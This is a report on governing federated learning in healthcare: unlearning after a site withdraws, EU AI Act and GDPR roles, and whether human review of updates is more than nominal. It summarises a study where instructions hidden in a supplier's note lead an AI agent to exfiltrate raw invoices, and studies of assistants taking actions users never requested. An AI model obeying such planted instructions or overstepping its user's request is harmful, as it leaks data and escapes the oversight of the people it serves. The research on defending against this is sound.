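Some methods let participants do the checking. Goswami's includes a fingerprint check that they can use to confirm the removal. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) uses a type of hash that lets anyone work out the hash of a combined result from the hashes of its parts. A departing device can therefore check whether the server's result has the expected hash. A match confirms that the server did the agreed calculation on the agreed inputs, but not that the calculation removes the device's influence. In the example with hospitals A, B and C, a server could prove that it had correctly subtracted 5 from 6.5, but the result would still be wrong.

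Phones need a different solution, because a server that keeps no identifiers cannot find one person's past updates. In Google's new system, the keys to uploaded data also expire, after 30 days in one example, so later retraining would need fresh uploads. The protection comes mostly from limiting each person's influence in advance, and its strength depends on the limit. For seven of the models in Xu and colleagues' study, ε was between 5.1 and 9.6, so the guarantee alone was fairly weak.

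### What a departing site can demand

A site can stop contributing without anyone's permission by disconnecting its machine. It may also want the coordinator to delete its stored updates, remove its influence from the current model, provide evidence of the removal and tell everyone who received the model. Those steps depend on the federation agreement and on whether anyone can carry them out. The agreement should separately settle whether the site can keep using the model it helped to build. In Fenoglio and colleagues' design for Open Health, permission to contribute to a model does not include permission to use it.

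In *Dissolution of Continuity of Ethical Governance in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) warn that the remedy may be unclear when a site withdraws after aggregation. They recommend exit clauses and records of each site's contributions. They also propose that reviewers score every project from 0 to 3 on whether somebody can pause, correct, delete, unlearn or retire the model. A project scores 0 if a named person or body has enforceable powers to do so, and 3 if nobody can suspend the model or honour a withdrawal. The scale is untested, but a federation could usefully try to name that person or body before training begins.

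Whoever is responsible for removing a departing hospital's contribution from the model needs to know which training rounds the hospital joined, which saved model predates them, which code and settings the federation used, where every copy of the model went, and which models others have built from it. That person also needs the authority to act on these records. Retraining takes computing time at the remaining hospitals, which may object to paying for another member's departure, so the federation's agreement should oblige them to take part or say who pays.

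The person must also be able to question a removal request. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, point out that a malicious participant could request removal to damage the model, for instance by taking away the examples of a rare category. A participant that leaves in good faith can do the same damage, as hospital C would if it left the Open Health federation and took most of the cancer-related images with it.

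Porter and colleagues want hospitals to treat unlearning like any other change to a clinical system, with limits on how much performance may fall, checks on patient groups and approval by a designated body. If the new model fails, they recommend rolling back and referring the matter to a safety committee. Rolling back is sound advice for a software fault, but after a withdrawal, the previous model is the one trained on the data the site or patient wanted removed. The committee would have to choose between using that model for a while longer, accepting a worse one, or doing without a model until a better one is ready. Unless it also removes the old versions from the list of models approved for rollback, an engineer responding to a later emergency could unknowingly restore the withdrawn data's influence.

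## What does the law require, and who is responsible in a federation?

A federation can choose most of its own approval steps, but a model that doctors use on patients must also meet legal requirements. In the EU, the main law on human oversight is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The Act does not explicitly require anyone to approve the hospitals that train the model or the updates they send.

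A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as judging creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A diagnostic model comes under Annex I if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

### When the duties start to apply

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Banks that train a credit-scoring model together (Annex III) therefore have eight months less to prepare than hospitals that train a diagnostic model together (Annex I). The EU postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Papers written before July 2026 often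 say that the duties start in August 2026.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a company began selling a diagnostic model in July 2028, it could generally keep selling it unchanged without meeting the new duties. But federations often retrain their models, and the amendment does not settle whether a few more rounds of training on new patients' data would change the system's design.

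The duties may also narrow for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements there, including those on human oversight.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text as amended, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The provider is roughly the company that sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

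As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow its output even when it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse what it recommends
- intervene, or stop it safely

A separate provision, Article 26(2), requires the deployer to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

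How a model was trained affects the first ability on the list. The sepsis model in the earlier example detected 85% of cases overall but only 40% at the smallest hospital. A doctor there who knew only the overall figure would not understand the model's limitations. The Act requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, but it does not specify whether a federated model needs a figure for each site. Without a figure for their own hospital, that doctor probably could not oversee the model effectively.

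Article 14 does not mention participants, updates or training rounds. A company could comply with it without anyone reviewing a single update. The company would be in breach if doctors could not override the finished system, even if a committee had approved every update.

The article requires approval only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

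### Approving every output is not the same as overseeing the system

If a doctor must approve each of the model's results before it reaches a patient's file, but approves them all without reading them, the results are the same as if the software had approved them automatically. A colleague who knows the model's weak points, watches for unusual patterns and can switch it off may prevent more harm, even though most results go out without his involvement.

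Baum and Laux use this difference to interpret the law. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene, to reduce its risks substantially. A compulsory approver may not meet that definition. They acknowledge that "substantially" is hard to define because people have not agreed on a measure of when a system is safe enough.

They contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Read literally, Article 22 concerns whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 concerns whether the human can oversee the system effectively, so the doctor who approves everything might satisfy Article 22 but not Article 14.

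The contrast is weaker in practice than on paper. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that reject the literal reading of Article 22. Under these guidelines, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture does not count as review. The EU's Court of Justice also took a broad view in the SCHUFA case, which Baum and Laux mention. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a later human signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22.

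Article 14, on human oversight, provides another objection. Baum and Laux argue that an overseer, as such, stands outside the normal chain of decisions and corrects it when necessary. But the article requires two people to confirm a biometric match, which makes them a necessary part of that chain. The Act therefore seems to treat compulsory approval as one possible oversight measure. Baum and Laux's narrower point survives this objection, because a signature alone does not show that anyone exercised oversight.

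One person can also do both jobs, and in a small hospital there may be nobody else. Baum and Laux accept this, but warn that someone who helps to run a process may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest having someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, or having the system show where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Someone who only monitors keeps that distance but may get out of practice.

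Neither article covers admitting a hospital or accepting its update, since these are not outputs of a system in use or decisions about a patient. The argument still seems useful there. A federation that required a signature for every update would have more approvals than one with a trained operator who could halt the run, but not necessarily better oversight.

### Other duties that reach the training process

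Several of the provider's other duties under the AI Act depend on how the model was trained. The Act does not specify how these duties apply to federated learning, so the last column shows what they could mean in practice.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Possible evidence from a federation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | An assessment of bad updates, privacy leaks and poor results at individual sites |
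| Data governance (Article 10) | Use suitable training, validation and test data | Each site's data checks, and an assessment of the combined population |
| Logging (Article 12) | Enable the system to record events automatically | Records of which version each hospital used, and when |
| Robustness and security (Article 15) | Protect the system against faults and attacks, including poisoning | The aggregation rule and tests of how well it works |
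| Quality management (Article 17) | Maintain procedures for development, data and responsibility | Records of who approved the code, the sites and the release |

Data governance is difficult when the provider has no access to the data. Article 10 requires data sets to be relevant and sufficiently representative (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Each hospital can check its own records for errors, but none can tell whether the combined data represents the patients doctors will use the model on. AEPD points out that nobody in a federation can compare records across sites or check the training data as a whole. It suggests that the coordinator could request statistics from each site, and that sites could monitor and rebalance their own data.

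Checks for bias may require information about health or ethnicity, to which the GDPR gives special protection. The European Union's amendment permits such checks when they are strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. The data must not go to other parties, so a federation would probably have to run the checks inside each hospital. The amendment extends this permission to deployers, so a hospital may check a system it bought for bias, but does not have to.

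The logging duty may not apply to the training rounds. Article 12, in the unofficial online copy *EU AI Act*, requires logging "over the lifetime of the system", but the purposes it gives mostly concern a system already in use: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting monitoring after sale, and monitoring the system's operation. A provider would still be wise to obtain a training log, because without one it might be unable to show which hospitals' data went into the model.

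The European Commission's *Article 15* comes closest to regulating the updates. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). AEPD instead uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with a participant's update. Such an update is not training data, and it is debatable whether it is a pre-trained component. The article also refers to "unauthorised third parties", but a hospital that sends a bad update may be an authorised member of the federation.

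A regulator would probably still expect a defence against bad updates, since the same article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. But the article does not require a person to provide that defence, so a robust aggregation rule might be enough. The article also does not forbid hiding the updates with secure aggregation.

### Four hospitals, a university and a company

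Suppose four hospitals train a model to find lung cancer on scans. A university runs the server and gives the finished model to a company, which builds it into diagnostic software and sells the software under its own name. Three of the hospitals buy the software, and the fourth never uses it.

| Party | Likely role under the AI Act | Likely role under the GDPR | What could change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
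| Company | Provider | None during training; controller if the model contains personal data | It also helps to decide how the hospitals use their data |
| University | Supplier to the provider | Joint controller or processor | It offers the system for clinical use under its own name |
| Three hospitals that buy the software | Deployers, and perhaps suppliers | Controllers of their own patients' data | They substantially modify the software |
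| Fourth hospital | Perhaps a supplier | Controller of its own patients' data | It starts to use the software |

The company's role is the clearest. The definition that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur quotes covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The company did not train the model, but it turned the model into a system, and the Act mainly regulates complete systems. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act regulates models by themselves only if they are general-purpose, and a lung cancer model is not.

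If the university had already released a complete high-risk system, the company could still become the provider by putting its own name on the system. The European Commission's *Article 25* allows a contract to allocate the duties differently. Without such a contract, the university would cease to be the provider but would have to supply documentation, explain known limitations and give the company access for testing.

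The university could become a provider without charging anyone, because letting the hospitals diagnose patients with software under its name would count as putting a system into service. According to *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Act excludes systems used solely for scientific research, as well as testing and development before a system goes on the market. But the company will later have to show that the training data was suitable, so the university should keep the evidence even if the Act does not apply to its own work.

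A hospital that adapts the software to its own patients may also take on more responsibility than it expects, because under Article 25 anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. FedMAP, the method in the iron deficiency study, adapts the model to each site. Nannini and colleagues, who write about AI agents, distinguish adaptation that the provider anticipated from a substantial modification. By that test, the company should describe the planned local adaptation in its documentation before it sells the software. A hospital whose engineers retrained the model on their own initiative would have a much weaker case for remaining only a deployer.

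The company has most of the duties but must get most of the evidence from the hospitals and the university. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and any third party that supplies a model, tools, components or processes for a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, access and help that the provider needs. The July amendment added models to this list and made breaches punishable by fines. The duty does not cover suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, so the developers of Fed-BioMed would probably not need an agreement with every company that used their software.

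It is unclear whether each hospital is also a supplier. An update becomes part of the model, so it could count as a component, but the Act does not discuss updates. If the company signs only with the university, the university needs matching promises from the hospitals. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act, and a federation is a good example.

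One of those promises should be that the hospitals will let an outside assessor examine their data, on site or remotely. When an independent body assesses a medical device that contains high-risk AI, Annex VII of the Act entitles that body to access the training data where relevant and necessary, remotely if appropriate. The company cannot grant access to scans it has never held, so without the hospitals' agreement it may discover the problem when it is ready to sell.

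### Who is the data controller?

The GDPR assigns responsibility separately from the AI Act. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. Each hospital is the controller of its own patients' records. If the university only runs the server as the hospitals direct, it is probably a processor. If it also designed the study and chose which patient data to use, it is more likely a joint controller with the hospitals, even though it never sees a record.

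AEPD says that federated learning does not exempt anyone from data protection law. The controller must judge case by case whether the updates could reveal personal data, and should do this when the system is designed. In this example the four hospitals probably need to make that judgment together, because each receives a model trained partly on the others' patient data.

If someone could extract patients' data from the finished model, the company may become a controller when it receives and sells the model, even though it took no part in the training. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation would help the company assess whether the data could be extracted.

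### Law, contract and advice

As of December 2026, the GDPR and medical device law bind this federation, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. None of the AI Act articles discussed here requires existing members to vote on admitting a new hospital, or requires a person to examine a suspicious update. The hospitals can make these steps compulsory in their federation agreement, and the company can make them a condition of taking the model. A hospital that then skipped a step would breach a contract, but not necessarily the AI Act.

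Official guidance, such as the guideline on Article 14 from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, can influence how regulators apply the law but does not create the same obligations. Technical standards are also voluntary, although a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply. Nannini and colleagues reported in April that the draft standard on quality management had completed its public consultation, while the main drafts on risk management, data and human oversight had not yet reached that stage.

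The deployment guide from Singapore's GovTech addresses federated learning directly and lists the decisions that need a formal signature. The guide is only advisory, whereas the EU's binding rules leave these approvals to the organisations involved. A European federation could adopt Singapore's list in its own agreement, and the signed records would give the company some of the evidence it needs for data governance and quality management.

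## When does human approval stop making a difference?

A federation could collect a signature for every decision on GovTech's list and still produce the same model as one without reviewers. One test is to imagine replacing the reviewer with software that approves everything. If the federation would still admit the same hospitals, run the same code and release the same model, the oversight is nominal because it changes no decisions.

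A comparison of human review with automatic approval has to include bad requests, because a reviewer who has refused nothing this year may have received only good ones. It also has to account for deterrence, since researchers who expect somebody to read their code may take out the risky parts before they submit it, and automatic approval would remove that incentive. Even then, a difference in decisions doesn't show that review improves safety, because a reviewer who refused requests at random would change many decisions without making anyone safer.

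### What a reviewer adds to a filter

Suppose a filter misses 20% of bad updates, and a person reviews the updates it passes. Out of 100 bad updates, 20 reach that person.

A reviewer who judges them independently and catches 70% stops 14 and leaves 6:

0.20 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.06

A reviewer who sees the filter's reassuring score and mostly goes along with it might catch only 5%. That stops 1 and leaves 19:

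0.20 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.19

Without a reviewer, 20 bad updates would get through. Both federations could truthfully say that a person reviews every update the filter passes, but one lets through about three times as many bad updates as the other.

The 70% catch rate has to apply to the updates the filter missed, which are probably the hardest to recognise. Someone who catches 70% of all bad updates by looking for the same signs as the filter might catch almost none of the ones it missed.

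The effect of human approval also depends on which updates the reviewer sees. A federation short of staff might have a person review only the updates that the filter flags. That person can approve an honest cancer centre's update that was flagged by mistake, but cannot catch anything the filter missed, so at least 20 bad updates still get through. If the reviewer also wrongly approves 8 of the 80 bad updates that the filter flagged, 28 get through, 8 more than if the filter excluded every flagged update automatically. To catch some of the bad updates that the filter missed, someone has to examine at least a sample of the updates that passed.

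### Green's critique of human oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that people be free to depart from its advice, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. The paper finds little evidence that people can do what any of these policies ask.

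People sometimes agree with algorithms too readily. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Disagreement can also do harm. US judges regularly overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, which led to more detention. Green cites one case with a better outcome, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

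Green also objects that requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the frontline employee, who had little control over the system, instead of on the managers who chose it. Green argues that if managers trust an algorithm only when people frequently overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it. By the same reasoning, if an aggregation rule excludes an honest hospital in every round, the federation needs a better rule more than it needs someone to overrule the existing one 50 times.

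The title of *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) refers to the misleading use of phrases such as "human in the loop". Like greenwashing, humanwashing presents a system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks. The claim "Every hospital approves every project" would be humanwashing if staff at most of the hospitals clicked "approve" without opening the request.

Wilson and colleagues also cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and the gains were in tasks that involved creating something. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A federation should therefore expect more from a reviewer who knows why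 a hospital's patients are unusual than from one who rereads the statistics the filter has already used.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

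*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 38 of them (about 7%), an expert abandoned a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25% and accepted the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI corrected the expert's mistake. Under time pressure, these harmful switches were no more common, but the experts' estimates were less accurate.

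The two results are not directly comparable because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, while the mammogram figures cover only cases in which its suggestion was wrong.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answer and its sources and could change their own answer. This raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Physicians kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of the AI's sources seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when a source did.

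These numbers are small, but other studies also suggest that supporting evidence can mislead. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A chart beside a filter's score could also mislead a person reviewing updates.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnosis study were less accurate when given wrong recommendations than when working unaided. The review also reports that people defer more as a recommendation becomes harder to check. This is worrying for federated learning because a radiologist can at least look at a mammogram, while the coordinator's staff may have only a few statistics.

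### How review becomes nominal in a federation

The most familiar reason human approval stops making a difference is that reviewers have too many cases. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

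The agents may have improved, in which case more approvals would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues could not measure the quality of the code, but they think habituation better explains the drop in comments. A federation's staff would have an extra reason to stop looking closely if most of the updates a detector flagged turned out to be honest.

People who check one thing carefully may still approve another with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% also said they often approved some type of action, such as running a command, without close review. Reviewers at a hospital could similarly read a training plan line by line but ignore the settings supplied with it.

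Human approval also stops making a difference when the reviewer cannot interpret the evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the contents came from.

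The researchers showed requests of this kind to 80 volunteers, with 20 people seeing each of four versions. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
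| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better evidence more than halved the unsafe approvals, although the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Even with the best version, people approved about one unsafe request in four.

In a federation, requests that are harmless separately can reveal private information together. If two models are trained on the same patients except for one, comparing them may reveal something about that patient, as with two tables that differ by one patient. A reviewer who sees only the second request has no way to notice this.

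Under secure aggregation, a person who signs off each round sees only the sum of the updates, so the decision on a particular hospital's update would be the same whether that person was careful, careless or absent. Training staff would not help, because they still could not see the individual updates. Unless an agreed reviewer can open disputed updates, the federation should state that people approve the protocol and not the updates.

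A reviewer may also lack the authority to refuse. FLIP, the London AI Centre's platform, has tightened its rules on who can approve a project for a site. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) describes running the platform between sites in the UK and Thailand, using synthetic chest X-rays. Each site's administrator decided in a committee meeting whether to take part, and the software sent no job to a site without a recorded approval, but the approval roles were held at the central hub. Since a release in September 2026, only someone with permission at the site can approve a project for it, and the system records who did. Central administrators can no longer approve on a site's behalf just because they run the platform. The paper does not suggest that anyone misused the earlier arrangement.

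Human approval may stop making a difference when partners are waiting, even if the reviewer has formal authority to refuse. If nine hospitals have approved a project, everyone can see that the tenth is delaying it, but nobody may ever trace a leak to a hospital that approved too quickly. Manual review already takes much longer than the computing in some research environments, so a manager who wants to save time will try to shorten the review first. Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, warn that federated projects during the COVID-19 pandemic showed the risk of rushed governance when urgency overrides deliberation.

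Hospitals may also rely on one another's checks. People feel less responsible when others could act too, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, so adding reviewers can weaken a review. As an invented example, suppose one careful reviewer catches 70% of flawed programs and misses 30%. Three equally careful reviewers working independently would miss only 2.7% (0.3³). But if each reads less carefully because the other two are also checking, and catches only 30%, together they would miss 34.3% (0.7³), more than the one careful reviewer.

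Mir and colleagues found a related gap in the healthcare literature, where it is unclear who is responsible if a federated model harms a patient. The candidates include the hospitals that supplied the data, the developers, the coordinator and the hospital that used the model, and each can cite somebody else's approval.

Human approval can stop making a difference when someone later changes what was approved or uses it differently. A hospital may approve a model for adults and find it in use on the children's ward a year later, or approve a training plan whose settings a researcher then changes. Even if the original review was excellent, nobody has reviewed the current version or use. Hossain and colleagues' design guards against this by tying each approval to the exact action the reviewer saw and checking again if the details change.

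### What anyone has measured in a federation

No published study appears to have measured how often reviewers in a working federation miss a bad update, unsafe code or a model that leaks data. The closest evidence comes from a handful of people who tried tools for inspecting simulated participants. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) discusses the detection of abnormal participants mainly as a job for algorithms, with VADAF as an aid for people. FedReady's simulation skipped human approval. Garcia-Dias and colleagues involved real committees, but the committees had little reason to refuse because the images were synthetic and both partners were willing.

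Mir and colleagues systematically reviewed 38 studies of federated learning in healthcare, published between 2020 and 2024, and found that only 16 discussed governance. Of those, nine mentioned ethical review, two addressed representation for patients and other users of health services, and seven mentioned the need for oversight bodies, which is far from testing one. The review included only studies that explicitly considered ethics, so the proportion that discuss governance is probably lower in the field as a whole.

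Evidence therefore has to come from other fields. The tendency to accept wrong recommendations appears among radiologists, pathologists and other health professionals, and it probably extends to a hospital's data managers, since there is no obvious reason why they would be immune. Federations may strengthen it, because reviewers hear of their mistakes so late that they have little chance to learn from them.

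These percentages do not carry over to federations, partly because the experimenters made bad cases common: 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, and half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were unsafe. A reviewer in a federation might see one bad case a year. The volunteers also took about half a minute per decision. A committee that spends an afternoon on a hospital's application, and can phone the hospital, has a much better chance of noticing a problem.

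### Why the refusal rate is a poor measure

Suppose a hospital receives 200 requests to run code, two of which are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses those two and approves the rest, a refusal rate of 1%. Another reviewer, who wants to look strict, refuses ten at random. This reviewer has a refusal rate of 5%, but also about a 90% chance of approving both dangerous programs.

A low refusal rate is compatible with excellent review, especially if researchers talk to the hospital and fix problems before they apply. It can also result from approving requests without examining them. Green describes official guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. A reviewer who knew about such a standard could meet it by refusing a few harmless requests.

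The federation needs to know how often people refuse bad cases and how often they refuse good ones, as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Before each human decision, it could also record what the software would have decided, then look into the cases where the two differ. If they never differ, the federation has a reason to test the reviewer, but that alone doesn't prove the review is useless.

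### Ways to strengthen a review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that relying on automation erodes the skills people need for oversight. It collects remedies from research on automation and human attention, several of which would suit a federation. The table also includes remedies from other sources.

| Problem | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
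| Nobody knows whether the reviewer still notices errors | Planted test cases | Staff may learn to recognise the tests |
| The reviewer copies the filter's score | A recorded judgement before seeing the score | People can still change a correct judgement |
| There are too many cases | Review by risk | The sorting may be wrong |
| One person has blind spots, or sites rely on each other | Two independent approvers | Each may rely on the other |
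| Nobody can tell what the reviewer considered | Written reasons | Reasons can become standard phrases |
| The reviewer cannot afford to say no | Protected power to refuse | Power does not improve judgement |
| The model, code or purpose has changed | Expiry of approvals | Frequent renewals become routine |

Planting known bad updates among those under review is the most direct way to apply the test for nominal oversight. Ten are enough to identify a reviewer who approves almost everything. A reviewer who catches 70% of bad updates has about a 99% chance of catching at least four out of ten, while one who catches 5% has about a 0.1% chance. Ten would not reliably separate a good reviewer from a mediocre one, since someone who catches half of bad updates would catch seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time.

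A federation would have to intercept each planted update before aggregation so that a mistaken approval could not damage the model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test could be given a break, different duties or more training. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may start optimizing for what is measured. Telling staff about the tests and keeping the results out of performance reviews would help.

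Recording a judgement before seeing the software's score should make reviewers less likely to start from that score, but it does not always stop them from deferring to the software. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so the physicians might have done even worse without this precaution. The first judgement also provides a record, so if a hospital's reviewer repeatedly writes "refuse" and then approves after seeing a good score, somebody can ask why.

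Focusing review on riskier cases saves people's attention for them, but it may not make people more careful with those cases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged every action.

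The comparison is imperfect, because people who had forbidden a type of action never saw requests for it. Software that assigns actions to categories can also make mistakes. When Yan tested such software, a rule against a category failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in it. A federation that reviews cases by risk should therefore also send a person a random sample of those rated low-risk.

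The benefit of a second approver depends on keeping the two apart until both have decided. If each catches 70% of the bad updates that the filter missed, and their errors are independent, the share that gets through falls from 6% with one approver to 1.8% with two. If the second approver trusts the first, it stays at 6%. An automated check can also supply independent evidence. In *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a separate verifier recalculates some of the measurements that a participant reports about its model, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on the participant's own figures for them. But the verifier's result depends on the quality of its own test data, and if two reviewers look at the same misleading result, their errors are no longer independent.

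Written reasons make a decision easier to check later, and those from FedReady could help somebody find a hospital the system wrongly turned away. But Xu and colleagues also point out that a plausible misreading of an ambiguous codebook could lead to an unsuitable site being admitted, and a written reason might make that mistake more convincing. The experiments on explanations are similar grounds for caution, although they tested reasons supplied by software. A reviewer who has to write down what would change the decision may think harder than one who reads an explanation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking such questions at high-stakes moments, but none of these studies tests them in a federation.

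Reviewers need the power to refuse, but Green's evidence shows that this power alone does not lead to better decisions. FLIP's change protects a site from central administrators. Sun and colleagues' Cortex-FL similarly requires an answer from the owner's own application window before an AI agent can publish, join, train or pay. Neither measure protects a junior data manager from pressure by an impatient head of department. To provide that protection, the hospital would have to separate the reviewer's job from the project's success, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and the federation agreement could say that a refusal does not count against the site.

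Expiry deals with approvals that have gone out of date. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) proposes letting people halt admission or publication in an emergency for at most 72 hours, with a logged justification. Without the limit, a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone deciding it should. Ordinary approvals are harder to time. If they expire every month, the hospital may renew them routinely without reviewing them. It makes more sense to end an approval when the code, settings, data or purpose changes, and to add a longer time limit, such as a year, to catch unreported changes.

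Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. Rotation would break the habit of approving a familiar researcher's requests, but it would remove the person who remembers what a hospital's updates normally look like. Inspecting runs of approvals seems the better choice for a small federation.

### Should fixed rules replace weak reviewers?

Because people miss so much, a federation should arguably rely on fixed rules and formal guarantees instead of human approval. A limit on update size applies equally to the first update and the ten-thousandth, and a differential privacy guarantee holds whether or not anyone is paying attention.

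Yan's experiment gives this view some support. In a third group, a language model allowed some of the assistant's actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven excessive actions, but users then approved 46.1% of them. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions the task required. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitoring software as an automatic gate, without human reviewers. For one AI agent, it reduced the unsafe actions that went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little loss of legitimate work.

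However, the researchers in both experiments had decided in advance which actions were unsafe or excessive. Some of the people who approved an unrequested call to the airport may have wanted the assistant to make it. A federation often has no predetermined right answer for judging an approval, as with the cancer centre's unusual update.

People must also choose the rules and limits behind any formal guarantee. If nobody can override a gate, as with Open Health's, a mistake in its rule applies to everyone. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* proposes that people vote on rules before they know the training results, so that the coordinator cannot relax a safety threshold to save a disappointing model. This makes manipulation harder, but the vote is still a human approval, and voters could treat it as a formality.

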